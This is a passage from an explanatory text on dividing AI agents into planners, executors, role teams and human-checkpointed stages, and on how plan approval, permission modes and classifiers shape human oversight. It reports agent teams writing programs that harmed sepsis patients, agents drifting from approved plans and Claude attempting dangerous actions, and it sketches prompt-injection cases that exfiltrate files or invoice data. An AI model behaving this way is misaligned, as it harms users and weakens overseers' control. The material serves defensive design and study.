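A designer can divide an agent's work among several components instead of leaving it all to one model in a loop. In a planner–executor design, one component writes a plan and another carries it out. Other designs give several models named roles, or prevent the model that chooses actions from reading text an attacker could have written. But the components don't necessarily match the four stages, and one component can pass what it finds back to another. Whether a design restores the boundaries depends mostly on what each component can read and choose.

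### A plan that can't change

An early example is ReWOO ("reasoning without observation"), which Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) developed as an alternative to ReAct. A planner reads the request and writes all the steps at once, with a tool for each step and a placeholder such as #E1 for its result. A worker runs the tools and fills in the placeholders. A solver then reads the request, the plan and the results, and writes the answer.

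request → planner → full plan → worker → results → solver → answer

Nothing flows from the results back to the planner. A ReAct agent picks each action from a context that contains all the earlier results, π(aₜ | cₜ). ReWOO's planner picks the whole list from the request alone:

π(a₁, a₂, …, a_T | request)

A later step can still use an earlier result by referring to its placeholder. For example, a plan to find out where a film's director was born might have three steps: look up the film and save the result as #E1, extract the director's name from #E1 and save it as #E2, and then look up #E2.

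The main purpose was to save tokens, because a model in a loop rereads the whole history at every step. Suppose the instructions and the request take up 1,000 tokens and each step adds 300. Over ten steps, the looping model reads 10 × 1,000 + 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 9) = 23,500 tokens. ReWOO's planner and solver together read about 2 × 1,000 + 10 × 300 = 5,000.

On six public benchmarks with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate on average. The accuracy gain is surprising, since an agent that can respond to what it finds should do better. Xu and colleagues examined 100 failures of each method on HotpotQA and found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. When two tools failed, ReAct often alternated between them until it ran out of context space. The result probably has more to do with how easily a 2023 model got confused by a long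 context than with the value of fixed plans.

Fixed plans work badly when the planner knows little about the situation. Xu and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, the household game, in which the agent has to put a vase in a safe. A planner that doesn't know where the vase is has to list every drawer, shelf and cabinet in advance. In the nightly job, the planner would have to choose a repair before anyone had read the log. A fixed plan does separate the choice of actions from the evidence, but it puts the decision before the analysis, and a repair should be chosen after the analysis.

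### Replanning

The usual remedy is to let the planner revise the plan. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three phases: write a full plan, carry out the steps, and plan again if execution fails. It recommends this for well-defined tasks with known tools, and ReAct for exploratory tasks where each result determines the next step.

request → planner → plan → executor → results → planner → new plan → executor → …

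If the planner runs again at step r, it chooses the remaining actions from everything the agent has found so far:

π(aᵣ, …, a_T | cᵣ)

This is the ordinary agent loop's policy, except that it picks several actions at a time. An agent that replans after every step is essentially a ReAct agent, and one that never replans is ReWOO. Designers can choose any replanning interval in between.

In the nightly job, the first plan might be to read the log, remove the damaged row and run the job again. The executor then finds 412 rows from one shop with dates that put the day before the month. The planner has to interpret this and decide what to do, and it may do both in a single response, such as "the shop has changed its format, so convert the dates". That would merge analysis and decision again when the evidence matters most. If someone has planted an instruction in the comments column, the planner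 may now read that too.

A designer could restore the boundary by splitting each replan into two calls. In the first, the model would write only a diagnosis. The harness would wait until a person had seen the diagnosis before making the second call, in which the model would choose the repair. This would add a delay every time the plan fails, which is often when the user is most eager for the agent to continue.

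### When the executor decides

The more precisely the planner writes each step, the more of the decision it makes. "Convert the 412 dates from day-first to month-first" leaves the executor little to decide, but given "Fix the date problem", the executor has to decide whether to convert the dates, skip the rows or rewrite the program.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building such systems, describes executors with very different amounts of freedom. The simplest is an ordinary program that calls a predefined function for each step of the plan. Another uses a small language model to match each plain-language step to a tool and fill in the inputs. The freest is a complete ReAct agent that receives one step as its goal. With this kind of executor, the planner makes the large decisions, but the executor still makes smaller ones as it acts.

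In *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024) used models at both levels to run equipment in a small production system. A manager agent turned a user's request into sub-tasks, and an operator agent controlled each machine module. When a sensor detected a carrier at the entrance to a conveyor, the operator agent wrote a short reason and a command to run the conveyor forward for a set time.

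The operator chose the command, so it made a decision as well as carrying out the manager's plan. But its instructions included standard operating procedures, which probably left it little freedom. An executor given a vague step and no such procedures can make choices as important as the planner's.

### Does planning first improve results?

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of agent on tasks that required several tool calls. The first was a plain ReAct loop. The second wrote a plan first but didn't have to follow it. The third received the plan as an instruction, and the fourth did too, after another model had checked the plan for errors. The study recorded whether the agent completed the task and whether every tool call was valid. A call was invalid if, for example, it used an identifier that the agent hadn't looked up yet.

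With GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from a function-calling benchmark, the results were as follows.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Runs with no invalid call |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 61% | 69% |
| Loop with an optional plan | 78% | 78% |
| Loop with the plan as an instruction | 94% | 47% |
| Loop with a checked plan as an instruction | 94% | 94% |

Agents completed far more tasks when they followed an unchecked plan, but more than half of these runs contained an invalid call. The agents recovered from 88% of these failures. An invalid call hardly matters if it is a failed search, but it could matter a great deal if a valid payment has already gone out before it.

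The benefit was smaller on other tasks. On a second benchmark, completion rose from 59% to 69% with an unchecked plan, but only to 63% with a checked one. On customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, GPT-5.4 completed the most tasks (51%) with an unchecked plan, but the plain loop had the most runs without an invalid call (95%). In a separate test on these tasks, checking the plan changed the share of fully valid runs by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. It also added about 40,700 tokens and nearly three minutes.

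Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a customer's replies can make a plan out of date. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible because the plan is written before the conversation.

Another comparison seems to favour planning more strongly. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) used 50 planning tasks written in ordinary language and checked every action against formal rules that the models couldn't see. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to write a complete plan, but no setup solved more than 40% when it acted step by step.

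The step-by-step agents could have requested the full description, written a plan and carried it out, so the environment didn't put them at a disadvantage. But they usually acted without checking the current state, and a single action that broke the rules ended the attempt. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is now old and weak, and the planning tasks had complete, fixed rules, unlike most office work.

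The models also recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts, so a confident, complete plan is poor evidence that the goal can be reached.

Training also affects whether planning first helps. In *HiPER* (2026), asking an untrained agent to plan and then execute cut its success rate on ALFWorld from 8.3% to 2.9%. After reinforcement learning, the same prompt change raised success by 13.1 percentage points with one training method and 4.4 with another. Planning first can help, but these gains don't show that the model has separated analysis from decision, because in most of these agents the executor is a loop that can do both.

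### Teams with named roles

Some designers divide an agent into a team, with a separate model session for each role.

request → researcher → analyst → coder → reviewer → result

The reviewer may also send work back to the coder. The role names suggest that the researcher acquires information, the analyst analyses it and the coder acts, but no role is clearly responsible for deciding. The analyst may recommend a repair, the coder may choose a different one while writing the code, and the reviewer may check only whether the code runs.

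In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) warn that role labels "may leave decision rights unspecified". For example, a critic may find a problem without the authority to stop the work. They propose listing each activity, who performs it and who can authorise its consequences. In the nightly job, the list might let the coder propose an edit, the reviewer block it, and only the employee rerun the job. Without such a list, the coder might run the job and email the report to 50 managers because nobody else had been given that decision.

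Zheng and colleagues point out that formal authority doesn't fully determine who makes a decision. An analyst who passes on only one of two plausible explanations has already made much of the decision, even if the employee gives the final approval.

Information can also get lost or distorted between roles, as it did in the notes AI-Q's agents passed on. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues that sorted agent teams' failures into flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work.

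Srinivasan and colleagues studied another failure, in which a team of agents made less safe choices than a single agent running on the same model. In their most detailed example, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500.

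Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases a lower cost was worth, which is a choice about V, the value of the outcomes.

Each team had a project manager, who divided the program into eight modules, and eight coders, who each wrote one. With Claude Mythos Preview, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A designer therefore can't predict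 a team's behavior from how its model behaves alone, or from how a team did on another task.

To explain the gap, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored an estimated 24.1 points higher than teams. Among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the estimated gap was 3.9 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of the original gap. Each agent did its own part, but often none looked after the whole program, which Srinivasan and colleagues call *diffusion of responsibility*.

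The 84% is a statistical association, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each program's results, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. But experiments that changed the teams support the same explanation, at least for sepsis.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Having the manager name one coder as *safety lead*, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by an estimated 26.4 points. Combining the lead with a written safety specification raised it by 31.8.

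The specification alone added 15.2 points but hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. It seems to have made their individual choices more cautious instead. On the news task, the combination was again the most reliable remedy, while the lead alone helped less consistently.

The reviewers could withhold approval of a module, but the lead was responsible for the complete program and could change any part of it. This supports Zheng and colleagues' advice to specify authority as well as roles. It is only indirect evidence about a researcher–analyst–coder pipeline, because these teams divided the work by module, not by stage, and all of them used Claude models.

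### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Security researchers divide agents for a different reason, to defend against prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

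With a fixed plan, an assistant chooses its actions before it reads any outside text. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to a manager, it plans two calls: read the calendar, then send an email to the manager's address. An instruction planted in a calendar invitation can't add another call or change the address, but it can change what the email says. Even a short list of permitted actions can be dangerous if untrusted text can influence their inputs. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant may only find and move files, but an attacker could still get it to move sensitive files to a public drive.

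A stricter pattern, credited to Simon Willison, uses two models. A *privileged* model plans and can call tools but never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's results as variables, which the privileged model can use without seeing their contents. For example, the privileged model can call the email tool with a variable as the recipient, and the software fills in the address.

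CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes this further by having the privileged model write a program. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call. If an attacker changes the address in a document, the policy can block the agent from sending private data to the new address.

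request → privileged model → program → interpreter → tools

tool results → quarantined model → values with known origins → interpreter

Tool results never reach the privileged model. In the nightly job, the program could read the log and the sales file, then have the quarantined model choose among "damaged row", "changed format" and "something else". The program would skip a damaged row, convert the dates if the format had changed, and otherwise stop and notify the employee.

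This restores much of the boundary between analysis and decision. The quarantined model estimates what has gone wrong, and the program specifies what to do about each possibility. The employee could read those rules before the job ran, or have the program ask them which repair to make. If the comments column contained the instruction to upload the password file, the worst it could do in this program is produce the wrong label, which might lead the program to leave out real sales. That is still harmful, but a wrong label, like the false altitude, can't give the agent new abilities.

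The disadvantage is that someone has to anticipate the possibilities. If the job failed because the disk was full, this program could only stop and notify the employee, whereas an agent in a loop might find the cause and free some space. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar loss for an agent that queries databases. If the model can't see the results, it can't judge whether they are enough to answer the question.

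*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL performs tasks about as well as an undefended agent, but later tests by other teams found a large drop in performance. In *AutoDojo* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of ordinary tasks without a defence and apparently only 28.1% with CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while SecureClaw, a competing defence that keeps the agent loop, completed 59 (61%).

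CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the SecureClaw comparison. Its protection comes from the interpreter's rules, so the case for its security doesn't depend only on test results, which can't prove that the next attack will fail. SecureClaw's developers ran CaMeL, a competing system, through an adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Still, CaMeL's low completion rate in both comparisons suggests that its protection does reduce the number of tasks it completes, at least for these versions and models.

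Separation becomes harder when the agent has to react to a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. Plans for the usual benchmark averaged 4.9 tool calls and 1.9 branches that depended on a language model's judgement. Plans for operating a computer averaged 41.1 tool calls and 24.2 such branches, in 213 lines of code. Text on the screen can't add a branch to the plan, but it may influence which branch the agent takes. An employee reviewing the plan beforehand would also have to find about two dozen of these decisions in the code.

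CaMeL can also protect a team of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that protecting agents individually substantially reduced the number of ordinary tasks they completed, and that extending the protection across the team generally reduced it a little further.

### The designs and the three tests

A harness can contain any agent by withholding tools, so the containment column covers what the division into components adds to that.

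| Design | Independent setting | Inspectable hand-over | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan (ReWOO) | Partly: the worker's tools are separate, but the planner chooses every step before seeing evidence | Yes: the full plan exists before the first tool call | Partly: results can't add steps but can change the inputs to later ones |
| Plan, execute, replan | Partly: planning is separate from execution, but analysis and decision merge at each replan | Only if the harness stops for each new plan | No: results reach the planner |
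| Named roles | Only if each role matches a stage and has defined authority | Only if the next role waits while someone reads the output | Only if each role has its own limited tools |
| CaMeL | Mostly: the quarantined model analyses and the program decides | Yes for the program, but it may be long | Mostly: text can change values and branches but can't add actions |

Passing a test also doesn't make a design a good choice. CaMeL does best in the table, but an agent that completes under a third of its tasks leaves the rest for someone to do by hand. A company might reasonably use CaMeL for payments and let a replanning agent search log files with read-only tools.

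### Fixed stages with a person between them

The stages are easiest to keep apart when a designer fixes them in advance and the work pauses after each one. *Interpretable Context Methodology* (Van Clief and McDermott, 2026) does this with numbered folders. An agent reads the instructions in the first folder, does that stage's work and saves the result there as a text file. A person can edit the file before the agent moves to the next folder and uses the edited version.

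stage 1 → file → person → stage 2 → file → person → stage 3

When each stage writes its output to a file, a person can inspect the hand-over without special software, or take over a stage by writing its file themselves. The files alone don't restrict what the agent can do, because a planted instruction can pass from one file to the next if the person misses it. The designer also has to limit the tools at each stage.

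Van Clief and McDermott recommend the method for work that follows the same sequence each time and needs human review at each step. They acknowledge that other frameworks are better when agents have to work in parallel, recover from errors automatically, or take different routes depending on what they find.

In *Towards automated data analysis*, Rodis (2026) tried a four-stage workflow on records from a Greek electricity network, covering 1.2 million customer accounts and 3,842 confirmed cases of theft. In the first stage, Gemini 3.0 Pro read a description of the data and suggested ways to group similar accounts. It wrote the code in the second stage, a person ran the code in the third, and the model interpreted the results in the fourth. Each stage that used the model began with a new session so that failed attempts from earlier stages wouldn't affect it.

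The person had to correct the work repeatedly. For example, one program used too much memory, and the first draft of the final report described groups of accounts instead of rating each one. These corrections show why the stops were useful, but the trial was a single demonstration and didn't include a comparison with an agent that did everything in one run.

The stages also didn't keep decisions out of the analysis. In the last stage, the model proposed labelling an account "high risk" under a given method if that method placed it in the riskiest 20% of its groups. That threshold implies a judgment about how bad it is to suspect an honest customer compared with missing a thief. A person who read the report as pure analysis could have accepted that judgment without noticing it.

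Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, offer a way to find such hidden decisions. They divide accounting work into four stages, adapted partly from Parasuraman and colleagues, then ask whether each task can be checked against fixed criteria or requires someone to weigh competing considerations. Copying loan terms from a signed contract is acquisition that a person can check. Judging whether a manager's email is credible evidence of new financing is also acquisition, but it requires evaluation, and they would have a person lead it.

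Under their rule, a new piece of work starts whenever the output or the criterion for accepting it changes. In the electricity example, this would separate calculating each account's risk score from choosing the threshold. Two people who applied the scheme to 20 invented cases agreed on the stage in all 20 and on the kind of judgement in 18, although both settled on a single kind in only 12. Huang and colleagues haven't tested whether dividing the work this way improves the accountants' conclusions.

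Fixed stages therefore work best for tasks like a monthly risk report, where the steps are known, each output is short enough to check, and a delay of an hour or a day does little harm. They suit the nightly job less well. The cause of a failure may require a step that nobody included in the sequence, and if the job fails at three in the morning, the diagnosis will go unread until someone arrives.

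## Does approving a plan return the decision to a person?

Coding agents offer a lighter version of fixed stages, called *plan mode*, which has a single stop. The agent investigates the task, writes a plan, and waits for the user to approve it. In the nightly job, the employee might read "convert the 412 dates, run the tests, run the job again" before the agent changed anything. This seems to put a person between analysis and decision, where Parasuraman and colleagues wanted one. But the employee's share of the decision depends on how closely they read the plan and what their approval allows the agent to do next.

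### What approval unlocks

A coding agent's harness has *permission modes*, which determine what the agent can do without asking. In *Dive into Claude Code*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed the source code of Anthropic's agent and found seven modes and a classifier around a simple loop. The classifier is a second model that reviews actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

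According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, Claude Code in plan mode reads files, runs exploratory commands, and writes a plan, but doesn't edit the user's code. Commands can do more than read, so a classifier normally reviews them. If the user turns this review off, any command outside a built-in read-only set needs the user's approval.

However, if the user started the session with the option to bypass permission checks, planning commands run with almost no checks, and the harness doesn't block edits before approval. Plan mode is then only an instruction that the model may fail to follow.

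When the plan is ready, the user can approve it and let the agent continue in *auto mode*, approve it but review each edit, or send it back with comments. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor before choosing. In auto mode, the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project folder skip this review because the user can inspect and undo them later.

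Approval switches the session to a new permission mode. Unlike CaMeL's program, the approved plan doesn't restrict the agent to a list of permitted calls. If a test fails for an unexpected reason, an agent in auto mode can edit a project file that the plan never mentioned without being blocked.

Users can also work without a plan. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most edits, commands and network requests. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* described this kind of approval as the default. In August 2026, the company began making auto mode the default instead.

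OpenAI's Codex has a similar option, Auto-review mode, which gives final approval of actions that cross a set boundary to a separate reviewer agent (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*). In both products, a model can therefore replace the human approver.

Sometimes the harness can't prompt a person for approval. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code suppresses permission prompts for helper agents that run in the background. The harness can still block these agents' calls, but the user doesn't make that decision.

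### The modes on the ten-level scale

The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry rates the product's autonomy from L1 to L4, because it resembles a simple chatbot in plan mode but takes many steps alone with automatic approval. Acquisition and analysis are highly automated in every mode, so the modes differ mainly in decision and action. The table rates the overall approach separately from the individual calls.

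| Arrangement | Overall approach | Each call |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval, then automatic running | 5 | 7 |
| Plan approval, then approval of each edit | 5 | 5 for edits |
| Approval of each call, with no plan | No separate approval | 5 |
| Automatic running with a timed veto | 6 | 6 |
| Automatic running with a report | 7 | 7 |

A user who watches an agent can interrupt it at any moment, which resembles the timed veto of level 6. But a command that deletes a folder may finish in under a second, so short calls effectively run at level 7, where the person learns of the action afterwards. A harness could provide a real level 6 by showing each call for ten seconds before running it.

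In auto mode, the classifier exercises the veto instead of the person, so for the person the mode is still level 7. If users see only a closing summary and have to open a log for the rest, the mode is closer to level 8. In the first row of the table, a single approval at level 5 therefore starts a long series of choices at level 7 or higher.

### Typing the data or pressing "accept"

Researchers studied a similar choice on flight decks. When a computer selects a new route or altitude, the pilot can enter the data by hand or press one "accept" button. Pilots caught more errors in automated decisions when they entered the data by hand, but this added to their workload.

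A pilot who types an altitude has to read it first, and may notice that it is too low for the mountains ahead. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to keep this kind of manual work at the action stage.

Approving a plan is more like pressing the button than entering the data by hand. In Claude Code, the user can approve a plan with Shift+Tab, which otherwise switches between modes. Rewriting the plan in a text editor is closer to entering the data.

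Some developers do much of this manual work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers concentrated their supervision on the plan so they would have less to supervise later. Some had the agent interview them about missing details. Others had several agents help build the plan and used the agents' disagreements to find weak assumptions. Helping to build a plan probably catches more errors than reading a finished one, for the same reason that typing an altitude does, but the study didn't measure that.

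### Approval fatigue

If an agent asks for approval often enough, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic and others call this *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%.

These rates don't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, someone has to show them a command they clearly should refuse.

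In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

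The testers had less to lose than a developer working on a real company's systems, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary work. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, and a classifier could block more of them by blocking more of everything. In an earlier test on 10,000 real calls, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain much of the difference. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that can run longer without stopping.

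Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier test on real misbehaviour, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted while trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Approving a plan can create the same problem, because a person may agree to "run the job again" without knowing that this sends 50 emails.

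Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts for single calls. This suggests they read plans more closely, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. A user may reject a plan because it needs more detail, and people who ask for a plan may be more careful or have harder tasks.

Many users avoid the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% have bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with checks bypassed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions.

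The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have stopped approving each call and started intervening when something looked wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise, but it protects only against harm that the user notices in time.

### When the plan stands in for the work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions. Counting decisions doesn't show which ones mattered most, but the split suggests that people have most of their influence before the work begins.

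People who approve a plan may then treat it as a description of work they haven't examined. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who regularly used coding agents. Most never actively looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they relied heavily on the plan as a faithful account of how the agent had worked, and judged the quality of the output partly by how good the plan seemed.

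The shortcut is understandable, because reading code that someone else wrote takes a long time, and the developers felt they had to review all of it again each time the agent fixed something. One developer found that agents kept going wrong after a correction, so it was better to stop, rewrite the prompt and start over. A good plan can prevent some of this work.

But an agent can depart from its plan. Another developer described agents making an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forgetting it hours later and deciding differently elsewhere. A reviewer who compares the result only with the plan may miss this. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, developers kept the plan visible throughout the work because they didn't trust the agent to remember it. This may help the agent follow the plan, but someone still has to check that it did.

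Dhanorkar and colleagues' study can't show how common the shortcut is. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were weaker. Developers may have more reason to trust a plan now, which would make the shortcut safer on average but more tempting.

### Which review catches more errors?

Suppose a task takes n tool calls, and each has a probability p of containing an error. A person who reviews every call notices a share d of the errors. The expected number that get through is

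n × p × (1 − d)

A person who reviews only the plan can't notice an error that the plan doesn't show. If a share v of the errors is visible in the plan, and the reader notices a share D of those, the expected number that get through is

n × p × (1 − v × D)

Per-call approval therefore lets fewer errors through when d is greater than v × D. For example, a hypothetical task with 100 calls and a 5% error rate has five errors to find.

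| Review | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Each call, with full attention (d = 60%) | 60% | 2.0 |
| Each call, after many prompts (d = 10%) | 10% | 4.5 |
| Plan that shows most errors (v = 80%, D = 75%) | 60% | 2.0 |
| Plan that shows some errors (v = 40%, D = 75%) | 30% | 3.5 |
| Plan that shows few errors (v = 10%, D = 75%) | 7.5% | 4.6 |

An attentive person catches at least as many errors by reviewing each call as by reading any of these plans. But at ten seconds per call, the review takes about 17 minutes, and the person's attention may fade. If it does, reading a reasonably detailed plan for three minutes catches three times as many errors as reviewing each call.

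The share v depends on the kind of error. A reviewer can see from a plan that the agent would skip the 412 rows instead of converting them, but not that it will mistype a file name or choose badly after an unexpected result. A vague plan shows even less. One developer in the interviews complained that a high-level plan produces high-level code that lacks details a person would have taken for granted.

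The formulas also count every error equally. If the agent picks the wrong repair, all the later work may be useless, so catching that error in the plan can matter more than catching several typing mistakes that the tests would find anyway. But a single wrong deletion can do more harm than all the other errors combined.

This is a reason to combine the two reviews. Suppose only five of the 100 calls could do lasting damage. Together, those five calls contain 0.25 errors on average. A plan review that catches 30% of errors, followed by attentive approval of those five calls, reduces this to 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.07, assuming the two reviews miss errors independently. The extra approvals take less than a minute.

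### How often should an agent stop?

Many users want something between a single approval and constant prompts. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, *Hedwig* (2026) found that 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treated the timing of checks as a problem of minimising time. They first watched eight people supervise agents that booked travel, filled in spreadsheets or played a cooking game. When a result was wrong, participants usually read the history from the beginning to find the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo the work from there. Checking too rarely therefore leaves more to read and redo after an error, but checking too often wastes time on steps that went well.

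A simpler version of the problem leaves out the time spent finding the error. If each step takes t seconds, each check takes c seconds, and each step has a small probability p of going wrong, the best number of steps between checks is roughly

k ≈ √(2c / (p × t))

Suppose a task has 30 steps of 20 seconds each, a check takes 20 seconds, and p is 2%. The formula gives √(40 / 0.4) = 10 steps. The table assumes that each check finds any error and that the second attempt succeeds.

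| When the person checks | Time spent checking | Average time spent redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 600 s | 12 s | 612 s |
| After every 10 steps | 60 s | 62 s | 122 s |
| Only at the end | 20 s | 155 s | 175 s |

Zhou and colleagues tested their own, fuller model with 48 participants who monitored agents and corrected the agents' mistakes. The model's schedule for checking reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it.

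The best schedule changes as agents improve. Zhou and colleagues cite agents that succeeded on only about 30% of multi-step benchmark tasks, and current agents are much more reliable. If p falls from 2% to 0.2% in the example, the best interval becomes about 32 steps. That is longer than the whole task, so under a model that minimises time, the person would check only at the end.

That would be a poor rule for actions that nobody can undo. The calculation counts an error as work to repeat, but the company can't take back a wrong report that has reached 50 managers. The step that sends the report needs a checkpoint even if the agent almost never makes mistakes. The calculation also assumes that people stay equally attentive however often the agent stops, and Anthropic's experiment suggests they don't.

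### Approving consequences instead of calls

Even a well-timed checkpoint may not show what the person needs to know. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine because the problem lies in an earlier step.

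Hossain and colleagues propose asking people to approve the consequence of an action. Their interface shows the user's original restriction verbatim, the exact action, and a statement that the attachment contains data from the raw invoice rows. The statement links to the recorded events that support it. Separate software records these events by tracking where each file's contents came from, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

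They compared four interfaces with 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
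| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further. The new interface did 7.9 percentage points better than the log after adjustment, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, which is where a summary ought to help most, the two did equally well, with people approving seven of 30 such requests under each.

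Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, but in ordinary use nearly all are safe, so people would probably become less alert. The better interfaces also take about twice as long to use as a short prompt. At 33 seconds each, 100 approvals would take 55 minutes, so this method suits only the few calls that matter most.

The software also has to find a consequence before it can show it. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions itself, the share of unsafe effects that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. A person may therefore not need to approve each case if a restriction is clear enough for software to check. A person is more useful when the restriction doesn't settle the decision and someone has to weigh the outcomes.

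### What the person gets back

A plan checkpoint lets the person veto an approach before much work would be wasted. This veto is valuable, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people use it. But vetoing one proposal isn't the same as choosing among the options, because the agent has already gathered the evidence, discarded some alternatives and ranked the rest. It may also have chosen its proposal for reasons that aren't in the plan.

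The person gets more of the decision back if the agent presents options. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude stopped most often to present options (35% of its stops), while 11% of its stops were to request approval or confirmation. In the nightly job, the agent could offer to convert the dates, skip the rows, or ask the shop to send the file again. The employee might know that the shop is closing for good next week, which would make a permanent change to the program pointless. An employee who saw only the plan to convert the dates might approve it without thinking of the closure.

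Approving a plan also can't return choices that nobody has made yet, such as what the program should do with a date it can't read. The employee will learn of that choice only by reading the code or asking. The email to the managers is easier to handle, because the harness can hold that one call until the employee has seen the finished report and the list of recipients.

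## What happens to people who supervise agents that decide and act?

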